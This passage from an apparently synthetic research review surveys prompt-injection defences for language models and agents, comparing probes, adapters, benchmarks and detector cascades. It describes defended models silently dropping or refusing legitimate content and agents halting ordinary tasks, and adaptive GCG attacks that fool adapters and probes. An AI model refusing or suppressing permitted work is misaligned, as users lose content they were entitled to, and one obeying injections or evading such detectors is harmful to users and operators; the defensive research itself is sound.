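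An operator still has to choose a threshold without knowing which inputs are attacks. Kale and Vishwanath tried a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool results in the training applications. In applications not used in training, the new probe then caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 80%. When they instead set the threshold to flag 1% of normal results from the application being tested, the standard probe caught 87% and the new probe caught 74%. Matched negatives are therefore most useful to a developer who can collect them from the application where the probe will run.

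The improvement generalised further than Shire and Kim's, but not completely. When harmless notices appeared in two attack formats that the new look-alikes had not covered, the probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained without matched negatives. Matched negatives also helped a simple word-frequency filter, whose false alarms on look-alikes fell from 81% to 4% in familiar applications. All these tests use AgentDojo, and Kale and Vishwanath did not test an attacker who adapts to the probe.

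### RedVisor's removable adapter

A model may obey an injection that it can recognise. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages in two separate tests, one asking them to classify the page and the other to carry out a task with it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test.

RedVisor makes the model check for an injection before it answers. Its designers, Liu and colleagues (not the LongPIBench team), first added a correct written analysis of each injection to the input. With that help, none of the attacks succeeded against three ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters. The designers still needed a way to produce such an analysis automatically.

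RedVisor numbers the sentences of the untrusted text and works in two phases. In the first, an adapter of about 70 million parameters is active, and the model either lists suspicious sentences with a reason for each or reports no injection. In the second, the adapter is off, and the original model answers the user with that analysis still in its context. Because the adapter sits above all the other layers, the model can reuse its stored computations from the first phase instead of processing the input again.

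Liu and colleagues built the training data from about 52,000 ordinary instructions. They kept a clean version of each, labelled as having no injection, and made further versions with five types of attack inserted at random positions. A program wrote the explanations by filling in templates. The adapter learns to predict these explanations word by word, using the standard loss for training language models.

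The attack success rates below are for the five types of attack on AlpacaFarm, with Llama 3 8B as the main model. Liu and colleagues reconstructed SecAlign themselves, and their version may be weaker than the original.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58–73% |
| Same written check, without the adapter | 42–66% |
| DataFilter | 13–21% |
| Reconstructed SecAlign | 4–11% |
| PromptLocate | 0–4% |
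| RedVisor | 0–4% |

The adapter was clearly necessary, since asking the unmodified model to do the check removed only a small part of the risk. RedVisor was about as effective as PromptLocate and much faster. Results were similar for questions about retrieved documents. On AgentDojo, where RedVisor only filtered the text before GPT-4o received it, it reduced attack success from 36–47% to 3–6%. In most of these experiments, the test attacks used new wording but belonged to the same five types as the training attacks, so they are a fairly easy test of generalisation.

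Liu and colleagues say that switching off the adapter "mathematically preserves" the original model's usefulness. The weights are unchanged, but the security instructions and the written analysis remain in the context and can influence the answer. In a comparison of answers to harmless requests, Llama's win rate was 85.8% with RedVisor and 87.3% without it. Any loss is therefore small. StruQ did far worse, with a win rate of 57% on one of the other base models.

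The adaptive test used GCG, with access to all the weights, to search for text that would make the adapter report no injection. Attack success rose only from 3% to 5% on Llama, from 4% to 7% on Mistral and from 3% to 4% on Qwen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the changes needed to fool the adapter also garble the injection, so the main model no longer follows it. But the search was only for text that fools the adapter. An attacker would also want the main model to follow the injection, and a search for text that does both could succeed more often. A separate GCG test against the main model alone had no success, but that search did not take the defence into account.

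### Semantic Overlays

An application usually knows which parts of its input came from untrusted sources, but it can ordinarily pass this information to a model only as more text or special markers. Semantic Overlays let the application mark the untrusted tokens directly, and small adapters then change the model's internal state only at those positions. Nothing an attacker writes can add or remove these marks. If the application marks nothing, the model behaves exactly as it would without the adapters.

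The adapters sit at the input of every layer except the first and have 49 million parameters in total. At each marked position, an adapter reads the internal state and adds a correction that depends on that state. For a harmless training text, the target is the frozen model's answer to the text without the mark. For a text with an injection, the target is the frozen model's answer to the same text with the injection removed. Penman also included tasks that ask the model to copy marked text exactly, so that it learns to read the text without obeying it.

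The study's most useful result is a comparison of several defences trained on the same data. It uses SEP, a benchmark that adds a harmless extra question to either the untrusted text or the trusted instructions. A good model answers the question only when it is in the instructions. The middle column counts only items where the model answered the question in the instructions. TensorTrust consists of attacks that people wrote for an online game, and it resembles nothing in the training data.

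| Defence | Trusted question answered | Untrusted question ignored | TensorTrust attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3.5 9B* | | | |
| None | 93% | 24% | 35% |
| LoRA with text markers | 80% | 97% | 12% |
| LoRA with special tokens | 68% | 98% | 8% |
| SecAlign's objective | 15% | 95% | 26% |
| Simpler edit on marked text | 93% | 99% | 10% |
| Semantic Overlays | 93% | 99% | 6% |
| *Llama 3.1 8B* | | | |
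| None | 91% | 30% | 69% |
| Meta SecAlign | 79% | 98% | 43% |
| Semantic Overlays | 89% | 99% | 4% |

The models with retrained weights tended to ignore the extra question even when it came from the user. SecAlign's objective did worst, at 15%, but that model was trained on Penman's own data. Meta's released model answered 79% of the trusted questions, so the objective doesn't necessarily cause such a large loss. The "simpler edit", a low-rank change at the same positions, performed almost as well as the overlay. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing only the untrusted text rather than from the exact design of the adapter.

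On other benchmarks with fixed attacks, the overlay reduced attack success from 99% to 0.5% on AlpacaFarm and from 12.8% to zero on AgentDojo. It only slightly impaired ordinary use. Accuracy on questions about marked passages fell from 48.8 to 48.4, performance on AgentDojo's harmless tasks stayed within a point of the original, and the model copied all 500 test passages exactly. In TensorTrust, the model became about four points less likely to grant access to someone with the genuine code.

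Meta SecAlign's results also depended heavily on the attack. Penman measured an ASR of 1% for it on injections in passages from HotpotQA and a similar collection, whereas Gong and colleagues measured 44% on HotpotQA. Many of the injections in Penman's test were requests for something conspicuous, such as displaying a phishing link.

Adaptive attacks did considerably better against the overlay than fixed attacks had. In Penman, an agent that knew about the defence made 222 attempts against an earlier version, and none of its direct claims of authority succeeded. In another test, a language model rewrote the injections, and 10.8% succeeded, compared with 97% against the undefended model. GCG, with access to the weights, succeeded on 36 of 50 AlpacaFarm items (72%). An attacker can't remove the mark, but the adapters compute their correction from an internal state that the attacker's words influence.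 A further 300 steps of training on such attacks lowered the rate to seven items (14%).

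## Measurements of the harm defences do to ordinary use

Researchers usually look for side effects by counting a detector's false alarms or giving a defended model ordinary benchmark questions. Both checks can miss a model that answers the user but leaves something out. Suppose message 31 in the office-move thread asks everyone to label their crates by Thursday. A model trained to resist instructions in emails might drop that request from the summary. No filter has flagged anything, so the false-positive rate (FPR) doesn't change, and the user doesn't learn that anything is missing.

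A defence can harm legitimate use through refusal, where the system withholds the answer, or suppression, where it answers but omits content the task required. In correct processing, the model reports, translates or counts an instruction in legitimate text like any other sentence, without obeying it.

### Telling suppression from correct processing

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces SecFid, a benchmark that tests whether a model executes an injected instruction, processes it as data or ignores it. Suppose a model has to list the universities in a document. A typical test attack demands a fixed word as the reply. This shows whether the model obeys, but not whether it processes the demand as data or ignores it, because the list would be the same either way. SecFid instead inserts a question asking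 which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has executed the question, one that adds Stanford to the list has processed the question as data, and one that lists only the other universities has ignored it.

The benchmark has 1,168 examples: 310 of this kind, 307 that ask for a count, 278 translations and 273 editing tasks. For translation and editing, a program checks whether the output is closer to a reference text with the inserted question or to one without it. The rates don't add up to 100% because a model can translate a question and also answer it, which counts as both processed and executed, and because some outputs match neither reference.

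| Llama 3.1 8B | Executed | Ignored | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

ISE and ASIDE change the model's architecture to help it distinguish data from instructions. DefensiveTokens are five artificial tokens that a developer places before the input. Training adjusts only the roughly 20,000 numbers that represent them and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the developer can omit the tokens when the input is trustworthy.

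DefensiveTokens and SecAlign both nearly eliminated execution. SecAlign raised correct processing by 16.8 percentage points but also raised suppression by 18.4 points. DefensiveTokens lowered correct processing by 12.5 points and raised suppression by 46.

The undefended model executed the inserted question in 574 examples. With SecAlign, the model still executed 1.2% of these questions, processed 54% correctly and suppressed 37%. With DefensiveTokens, it executed 3.0%, processed 27% correctly and suppressed 60%. DefensiveTokens also often suppressed questions that the undefended model had not executed. The published rates imply that it did so in about 280 of the other 594 examples, compared with about 95 for SecAlign and at most 90 for the undefended model.

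The way DefensiveTokens is trained makes suppression likely. When a training text contains an injection, the target is the undefended model's answer to the clean text, so training rewards leaving the injection out. SecAlign's training also rewards answering as if the injection were absent, so the target alone can't explain why SecAlign suppressed less.

These rates overstate how often a defended model would drop an ordinary request, because many of the inserted questions came with phrases typical of attacks. Across all 48 configurations of model, defence and reasoning setting, models processed an average of 73% of plain questions without executing them. Attack phrasing lowered that share by up to 36 percentage points within a task.

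No configuration scored well on both measures. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence ignored only 3.5% of the questions but executed 52%. Claude Opus 4.6 executed 15% and ignored 32%. In another test of 252 agent tasks, SecAlign's 8-billion-parameter model suppressed content in 63% of cases. Hermon and colleagues blame SecAlign's filtering, but the undefended Llama model suppressed content in 59% of cases, so the defence accounts for little of that loss.

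Further training can improve the trade-off. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model to prefer processing to ignoring, and ignoring to executing. On editing tasks held out of this training, correct processing rose from 43% to 81% and suppression fell from 54% to 17%, while execution stayed at about 1%. But they used only fixed attacks. *PISmith* (2026) found that other defences that preserved usefulness well were more vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, so the retrained model would need to be tested against one too.

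### Why the usual scores miss suppression

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* had also reported results for Llama 3.1 8B. With the defence, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 69.2% to 0.5%, while the model's win rate on general requests fell only from 29.1% to 28.5%. The win rate is the share of answers that a language model acting as judge prefers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. By that measure the defence does almost no harm to ordinary use, yet the same model suppressed more than half of the inserted questions in SecFid.

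If a model leaves out a sentence because it looks like an instruction, the attack success rate (ASR) counts the omission as a successful defence. The win rate misses the omission because only 208 of the 805 requests come with separate data, and few of those are likely to depend on such a sentence. Reading the answers may not reveal the problem either. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a note accompanying the SecFid study, points out that a translation with a missing sentence still reads fluently.

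Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, raise another objection to win rates, which is that two models can have similar win rates against a weak reference model and both be poor at the task. They recommend scoring models on tasks with known correct answers, and report that StruQ and the original SecAlign lost substantial general ability by that standard. The designers of DefensiveTokens say they don't know how the tokens affect performance on a wider range of such tasks. But a test with known answers will miss suppression unless some of the answers depend on instruction-like text.

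### Agents that need instructions from outside

Most of the AgentDojo tasks that PISanitizer spoiled depended on a legitimate instruction in the data. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that each depend on at least one such instruction. GPT-4o completed 53% of them with no defence or attack. ProtectAI's filter reduced that to zero, and PIGuard, designed to avoid over-defence, reduced it to 10%.

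Prompt Guard 2 did not harm ordinary use when there was no attack. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 21% of the tasks with the filter and 56% without it, because the filter discards a whole tool result when it finds an injection. Attacks still succeeded 27% of the time with the filter, compared with 38% without it. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign completed 55% of tasks without an attack and 53% under attack, and attacks on it succeeded 9% of the time.

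Training can also make an agent reluctant to act on legitimate guidance. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose user has asked it to change a password without further help. The undefended model retrieves a verification code with its tools and changes the password, while the defended model stops and asks the user for the code.

Dhouib and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 4 12B with Meta SecAlign's method. With no attack present, the share of AgentDyn tasks it completed fell from 61.7% to 45.6%. It scored about as well as before or better on five other tool-use benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the drop. A second model, Nemotron, lost less than three points on AgentDyn.

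In their own method, RAISED, a frozen copy of the model generates tool-use tasks, including some where a tool result contains a necessary next step. The frozen copy solves each task and then writes injections for some of the tool results. The copy being trained learns to match the frozen copy's next-word probabilities on the clean text, whether or not its own input contains an injection. The defended Gemma model completed 60.0% of AgentDyn tasks, and its attack success rate fell from 53.4% to 1.6% under fixed attacks. RAISED thus avoided most of the loss in task completion. It may still cause suppression, because its training target is again the answer to the clean text. The tests don't measure this, since they include no requests to report or translate an injected sentence.

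### Shortcuts learned in defence training

In many training sets for defences, attacks come late in the prompt, reuse the same phrases and cover few topics. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that models learn these patterns instead of how to recognise an attack. They tested StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 3 and Mistral on harmless inputs.

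The effect of position was tested by putting two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asking the model to answer both. The table gives the share of general-knowledge questions from MMLU that went unanswered.

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

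The undefended models failed to answer at most 4% of the questions, but the paper's appendix indicates that they were given one question at a time. It is fairer to compare the first and second questions put to the same defended model, where the difference in failure rates is very large. Li and colleagues call these failures refusals, but they counted any reply from which they could not extract an answer, so in some cases the model may have skipped the question without saying so.

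The prompts for Llama put the second question in the slot for untrusted data, where the defences train a model to ignore instructions. That placement can't be the whole explanation, because the Mistral prompts put both questions in the trusted slot. When Li and colleagues gave Mistral five questions at once, the undefended model kept answering, but the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

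The evidence on trigger words is weaker. The paper's summary says that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from a separate filter, LakeraGuard, which flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of the NotInject sentences with three trigger words. When Li and colleagues removed those words, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%, so the words accounted for only about 11 points, compared with 30 points for ProtectAI's filter. The StruQ and SecAlign models, which had to classify the prompts in this test rather than answer them, flagged between 0% and 16% of the sentences with trigger words, compared with 3% and 7% for the undefended models.

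The summary also reports accuracy losses of up to 40% on unfamiliar topics. The largest average loss in the topic results is 18.8 percentage points, for Llama 3 with StruQ, which fell from 31.6% to 12.8% accuracy. Li and colleagues did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Three of the four averages for defended models match the averages from the two-question prompts, so the position effect may account for much of the apparent topic effect.

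Better training data may prevent some of these shortcuts. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI designed partly to keep models from learning to refuse too much. Training GPT-5-Mini on it raised the model's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, with minimal loss of general ability.

### Refusing only when the model would obey

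Models ignore many injections, so a system that refuses every input that contains one often denies the user an answer for no benefit. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose refusing only when the model is about to obey the injection.

BASIS reads the model's attention before it writes its first word. Each attention head, one of the model's many small units for relating words to each other, spreads its weight over the whole input. For each head, BASIS calculates:

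ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

Two probes use these ratios. The first predicts whether the data contains an injection, and the second, trained only on attacks, predicts whether the model will follow it. BASIS refuses the input only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Qin and colleagues measure unnecessary refusals with a rate they call FPR-S, the share of attacked inputs refused even though the model would have resisted the attack.

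In one test, Qwen3-8B judged the sentiment of texts and faced 500 attacks against each of six developer prompts. With the most basic prompt, the model resisted 322 attacks unaided. A detector that refuses every injection would have blocked all 500 inputs, including those 322. BASIS blocked about 40 of the 322 (12.4%) and missed eight of the 178 attacks that would have succeeded.

With the two strongest prompts, the model resisted all 500 attacks on its own. BASIS almost never refused an input in those tests, but a system with no detector would have done just as well. The results with weaker prompts are better evidence that BASIS helps. Averaged over six models and four tasks, it refused 18.4% of the attacked inputs where the model would have resisted the attack anyway. In translation, the rate was 30.7%. It refused no clean inputs.

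An attacker who can see the probes' scores can weaken the defence. Qin and colleagues used GCG, the automated search from the adapter experiments, to find text that would control the model and fool the second probe. Twelve of 50 such attacks (24%) succeeded, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks against the same prompt.

BASIS therefore eases the trade-off between security and refusals, but it may not reduce suppression. In its evaluation, an attack counts as resisted if it fails to control the output, even if the model leaves out text that the user needed. Omitting text hardly matters when the task is to label a review as positive or negative, but it could spoil a translation. BASIS also needs access to the model's internal attention, which most customers of closed models don't have.

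### Who bears the costs

A user who gets a refusal knows about it and can open the original email, but a user who gets an incomplete summary has no reason to check. Senders can be harmed too. If the assistant leaves out a removal firm's quote because of a false alarm, the firm may lose the job without ever finding out why. When an agent stops halfway through a task, its user has to finish the work.

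A filter that is always on delays everyone, because it checks harmless requests too. *CausalArmor* (2026) calls this delay, together with the loss of usefulness, an "over-defense dilemma". False alarms also waste the time of the operator's staff. In their critique of defence testing, Jia and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lead to needless inspections and forensic work, and that operators eventually abandon the detector.

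Hermon and colleagues give a simple rule for when to remove a suspicious passage. If p is the probability that the passage would hijack the model, removing it is the better choice when:

p > cost of losing legitimate text / (cost of losing legitimate text + cost of a hijack)

If losing a legitimate sentence is nine times as harmful as a hijack for a translation service, the service should remove a passage only when p, the probability that the passage is an injection, is above 90%. If a hijack is 99 times as harmful as a lost sentence for a payment agent, the agent should remove any passage with p above 1%. These ratios are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate because the two harms fall on different people. The operator chooses the threshold and would have to answer for a hijack, while omissions mostly hurt users and the people who write to them. An operator who counts only its own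 losses will set the threshold too low and remove too much.

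## Fixed-attack tests of complete cascades

Nobody appears to have published an end-to-end test of a pre-filter, chunking and a contrastive adapter working together. BrowseSafe-Guard, the detector trained on twin web pages, comes close because it also scores each page in overlapping windows, but it is a single classifier. The nearest evidence about whole cascades comes from systems that combine one or two of the three layers with other checks, such as inspecting the model's reply. Their designers tested them with fixed attacks, so the results are closer to a best case than to a prediction of how the systems would perform in use.

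### A pipeline for a programming tutor

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compared defences for a chatbot that helps students learn to program. The attacker is usually a student who wants the full solution instead of hints, and a false alarm means the tutor refuses an honest question.

The pipeline has four layers. The first compares the student's query with 30 text patterns in English and Portuguese. The second encloses the student's text in markers and checks for attempts to break out of them. The third checks that the model's reply has the expected structure and contains no web scripts. The fourth monitors the whole session and can pause a student who triggers several blocks in a row.

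Maiorano tested the defences on 369 attacks and 111 legitimate queries, all of them synthetic:

| Defence | Attacks let through | Legitimate queries flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 69.65% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Full pipeline | 46.34% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 38.48% | 3.60% | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.22% | 1,471 ms |

NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit from Nvidia that, in this test, used GPT-4.1 to check each query.

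The patterns stopped 112 attacks, and the other layers raised the total to 198. The session layer stopped no attacks because the test sent each query on its own. Maiorano expects it to help when students keep rephrasing a request, but has not yet tested this.

The pipeline's measured FPR of 0% is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 111 legitimate queries. With a true rate of 2.7%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in that sample, so rates up to roughly 2.7% remain plausible. Real students may also phrase their questions in ways that the synthetic queries do not cover.

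NeMo's 18 false alarms were unevenly spread. It flagged six of the 21 legitimate questions written as if by a curious beginner, but only one of the 22 written as if by a security tester. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but beginners are the people a tutor most needs to answer.

Maiorano argues that no threshold lets Prompt Guard match the pipeline at similarly low latency. The pipeline's clearest advantage is its speed, because Prompt Guard and NeMo both had settings that did better on error rates alone. At a threshold of 0.05, Prompt Guard let through 40.7% of attacks and flagged no legitimate queries. NeMo's most permissive setting let through only 2.4%, also with no false alarms. An operator could not have known in advance that these settings would do so well. The Prompt Guard threshold in the table was chosen on separate calibration data for an FPR of at most 1%, but the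 actual rate was 3.6%.

It let through 73.5% of the Portuguese attacks, compared with 25.1% of the English ones, and about a third of the Portuguese attack patterns had no matching rule.

Maiorano then sent the 171 attacks that had passed the pipeline to a tutor based on GPT-4.1. The model provider's own content filter stopped 71 and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100, so no attack succeeded against the complete system. Maiorano did not send the 198 attacks that the pipeline had blocked. The provider's filter and the tutor might have stopped those too, so the test doesn't show how much the pipeline contributed to the result.

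### Calling a slower checker only when needed

*RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026) describes a confirming cascade for résumés at the job site Indeed, in which a small model flags résumés and GPT-5-mini reads only the flagged ones.

The small model is an existing injection detector with a rank-8 LoRA adapter, so RAPIDS includes both a pre-filter and an adapter. RAPIDS does no chunking, and its training was not contrastive, because each résumé in the training data appeared either clean or with an injection, but not both. Training still raised the detector's recall on synthetic attacks from 2% to 95% at the default threshold.

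Augey and colleagues then lowered the threshold until the detector caught 99% of the synthetic attacks. At that setting, it flagged 3.5% of clean real résumés. A second detector, trained the same way, flagged 67% of them, although it had flagged only 11% of the clean résumés in the synthetic test. The synthetic results were therefore a poor guide to which detector would work in practice.

The real test set had 168 résumés with injections and 1,777 without. The counts below follow from the published rates.

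| | Attacks caught | Clean résumés flagged | Average time | API cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 167 | 63 | 29 ms | None |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 166 | 7 | 2,441 ms | $389 |
| RAPIDS (both) | 165 | 3 | 115 ms | $13.70 |

The cascade missed one more attack than GPT-5-mini alone and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. The two models had three false alarms in common, compared with an expected 0.25 if their false alarms had been independent. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that some clean résumés are prone to false alarms from both models.

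The test probably overstates how well GPT-5-mini performs. To find the real attacks, Indeed ran a language-model classifier over incoming résumés and had people check what it flagged, so attacks that language models tend to overlook are missing from the set. Many of the real attacks were also simple. A list of 35 phrases caught 37% of the real attacks, compared with 0.2% of the synthetic ones.

A first stage can save money safely only if it sends the cases it would get wrong to a later stage. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* with GuardChain, a three-stage pipeline for detecting jailbreaks. GuardChain applies text rules first, then a word-frequency classifier that runs on an ordinary processor. Prompts that the classifier classifies with low confidence go to a small neural model.

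When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training data, the classifier handled 80% of them alone with almost no loss of accuracy. On five other collections, it labelled 72% of the attacks harmless with high confidence, so the neural model never received them. Adding the neural model raised the F1 score only from 0.435 to 0.573. As a partial remedy, Augey and colleagues suggest sending the neural model a random sample of the inputs that the classifier has cleared.

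Zhang and colleagues instead try to predict which detectors will be wrong. Their system, SCOUT, stores how each detector performed on 400 example inputs. For a new input, it looks up the ten most similar examples, and a model with four billion parameters uses them to estimate whether each detector will be right. SCOUT runs the small detectors that are predicted to be right and takes a weighted vote. If the vote is too close, it uses GPT-4o's answer instead, unless GPT-4o is also predicted to be wrong.

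The test had 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs:

| Defence | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of small detectors | 25.1% | 28.2% | 26 s |
| GPT-4o on every input | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| Cascade without the predictor | 9.0% | 6.7% | 463 s |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |

GPT-4o evidently accounts for much of the detection, since the small detectors missed a quarter of the attacks when they voted without it. The predictor accounts for the difference between the last two rows, which is seven attacks. Zhang and colleagues chose SCOUT's settings using these 450 inputs, so the advantage may be smaller on other inputs.

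More than half of the inputs in this test were attacks, which makes SCOUT's extra false alarms seem like a minor drawback. If only one input in 100 were an attack, SCOUT would catch five or six more attacks than GPT-4o per 10,000 inputs and wrongly flag about 500 more harmless inputs.

Adding two small detectors to SCOUT's pool reduced false alarms from 7.2% to 5.1% but raised the share of missed attacks to 10.2%. On two outside benchmarks, SCOUT missed fewer attacks than GPT-4o. On a third, IHEval, where instructions of different authority conflict, SCOUT missed 13.8% of attacks, compared with 0.8% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o flagged 37% of the harmless inputs, compared with 17% for SCOUT.

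Zhang and colleagues built a much simpler defence than SCOUT by fine-tuning a single four-billion-parameter model to label inputs as attacks or harmless. On the original test, the model was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for SCOUT, but on the three outside benchmarks the model caught only 25% to 47% of attacks.

### Which layer stopped the attacks

An ablation switches off layers one at a time or in combination to measure what each contributes. *PromptScreen*, published in December 2025, describes a pipeline that defends against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The pipeline's stages include a word-frequency classifier, a database that matches prompts to known attacks, and a pair of classifiers that check the text chunk by chunk. It has a pre-filter and chunking but no adapter. Its designers sent 1,456 attacks through each of three configurations and gave those that passed to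 gpt-oss-20b.

| Stages | Blocked | Passed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database and chunk classifiers | 737 | 719 | 15 |
| The same, plus text rules and Google's ShieldGemma | 957 | 499 | 4 |
| Word-frequency classifier, database and chunk classifiers | 1,405 | 51 | 0 |

The last configuration blocked 1,405 of the 1,456 attacks and the model resisted the other 51, although the designers write that the configuration blocked them all. It is unsurprising that the model resisted all 51, because only about 2% of the attacks that passed the first configuration succeeded. At that rate, 51 attempts would produce about one success.

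When the designers tested the word-frequency classifier alone, it blocked 96.5% of attacks, the same share as the full configuration, so the database and the chunk classifiers seem to have added nothing. It also blocked about 13% of harmless prompts. The designers overlook this problem because they misread their "specificity" of 96.5% as the share of harmless prompts allowed through. They counted harmless prompts as the positive class, so the figure is actually the share of attacks blocked.

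Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues ran a fuller ablation in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026). Their test system is a customer-support chatbot that retrieves documents to answer questions. The input layer checks the user's question with text patterns and a classifier. The context layer labels each part of the prompt with its source, tells the model which sources it may take instructions from, and scans all retrieved text for known attack patterns. The output layer checks the reply for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's assigned role.

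The test set had 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions, and the figures are averages over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Active layers | Attack success | Harmless questions blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Context | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input and context | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Context and output | 22.4% | 7.4% |
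| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The output layer was the most effective single layer, and removing it from the full system raised attack success from 11.3% to 31.5%. The context layer was the least effective by itself, but removing it raised attack success more than removing the input layer did. About a third of the attacks arrived in retrieved documents, which do not pass through the input layer.

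Together, the layers reduced attack success by 60.1 percentage points, which is less than the 79.6 points obtained by adding their separate reductions (27.2, 19.6 and 32.8). This contradicts Ahmed and colleagues' claim that the combined effect is larger than the sum of the individual ones. Multiplying the layers' effects is a better comparison than adding them. If each layer had stopped the same proportion of attacks in the full system as it did alone, 17.3% would have succeeded. The measured rate was lower, at 11.3%, as one would expect of layers that cover different routes into the system.

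The full system's FPR is hard to believe because it is lower than the input layer's alone, and later layers can't unblock a question that the input layer has blocked. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the context layer helps by letting fewer injections reach the output layer, but that can't explain the result, because the FPR is measured on harmless questions. The description of the data also has a gap, since the listed sources add up to 2,240 attacks and the full dataset has 2,840. The pattern across the layers is plausible, but another team needs to confirm the exact figures.

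In the same test, NeMo Guardrails had an attack success rate of 35.1% and an FPR of 8.4%. In the tutor test, it let no attacks through and flagged 16.2% of legitimate queries. The two studies differed in how they configured it and how they counted successful attacks, so neither result describes the product in general.

### Separating data from instructions

The context layer is meant to keep retrieved text from acting as instructions, whether or not it is detected as an attack. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, tested this idea separately from filtering. ResumeShield first removes text that a reader could not see, then normalises unusual characters, then deletes phrases that address the screening system. Finally, it places the résumé between reserved markers and tells the model that everything inside them is data. It also strips those markers from the résumé itself so that an applicant can't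 close the data section early.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (of 72) |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting suspicious phrases only | 61.1% |
| Removing invisible text only | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Markers only | 0% |
| Filters and markers | 0% |

The markers alone stopped every attack, and adding the filters did not improve the result. But Barach tested them on a simulated screener instead of a language model. The screener is a program that follows any instruction it recognises outside the markers and never follows one inside them. The 0% follows from that rule, as Barach acknowledges, and a real model would ignore instructions inside the markers less reliably.

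Ahmed and colleagues' context layer used written labels to mark retrieved text and also scanned that text, yet more than half of the attacks succeeded when it was the only defence. The models had not been trained to respect the labels. In the adapter experiments, models with that training resisted fixed attacks far better, so markers may be most useful together with an adapter. None of these cascades tested that combination.

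The filters in ResumeShield are still useful because they leave evidence for a human reviewer. The accompanying detector missed only four of the 72 attacks, and all four were visible on the page, where a recruiter could notice them. Hidden text escapes the recruiter but triggers the detector, which checks for concealment as well as wording. The detector flagged none of the 32 clean résumés, but with so small a sample, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be almost 9%.

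### Time and money

The delay a cascade adds depends mostly on how often it calls a large general-purpose model. The times below exclude the main model's reply. They come from different hardware and inputs of different lengths, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| System | Time per input | General-purpose model consulted |
|---|---|---|
| ResumeShield | 0.5 ms | Never |
| Tutor pipeline | 2.5 ms | Never |
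| Chatbot framework | 61 ms (median) | Never |
| RAPIDS | 115 ms | For about 3.5% of résumés |
| SCOUT | 880 ms | When the small detectors' vote is too close |
| NeMo Guardrails (tutor test) | 1,471 ms | Always |

*PromptScreen* is an outlier. It recommends its best configuration for real-time use but reports an average classification time of 47 seconds, and 450 seconds for the configuration with ShieldGemma.

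Averages can also hide long waits. RAPIDS clears most résumés in about 30 milliseconds, but roughly one clean résumé in 28 goes to GPT-5-mini, and the slowest 1% take at least 3.4 seconds. This delay hardly matters when a company processes résumés in bulk, but users would notice it in a live chat, and it would mainly affect those whose harmless messages look suspicious. In the tutor test, the slowest 5% of NeMo's checks took more than 4.7 seconds.

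Maiorano put the price of NeMo's model calls at $12.50 per thousand queries. The equivalent price for RAPIDS is just over one cent per thousand résumés, excluding the hardware for the small model.

These figures exclude the time spent checking alerts. Indeed's monitoring found injections in at least 0.01% of résumés. At that rate, RAPIDS would catch about 98 attacks in a million résumés and wrongly flag about 1,700 clean ones, so only one alert in 18 would be real. The model calls would cost $13.70, and if reviewers spent a minute on each false alarm, they would waste 28 hours. Attacks may be much more common elsewhere. Barach cites a study of about 200,000 résumés from another company that found hidden injections in around 1% of them. At that rate, about 85% of RAPIDS's alerts would be real.

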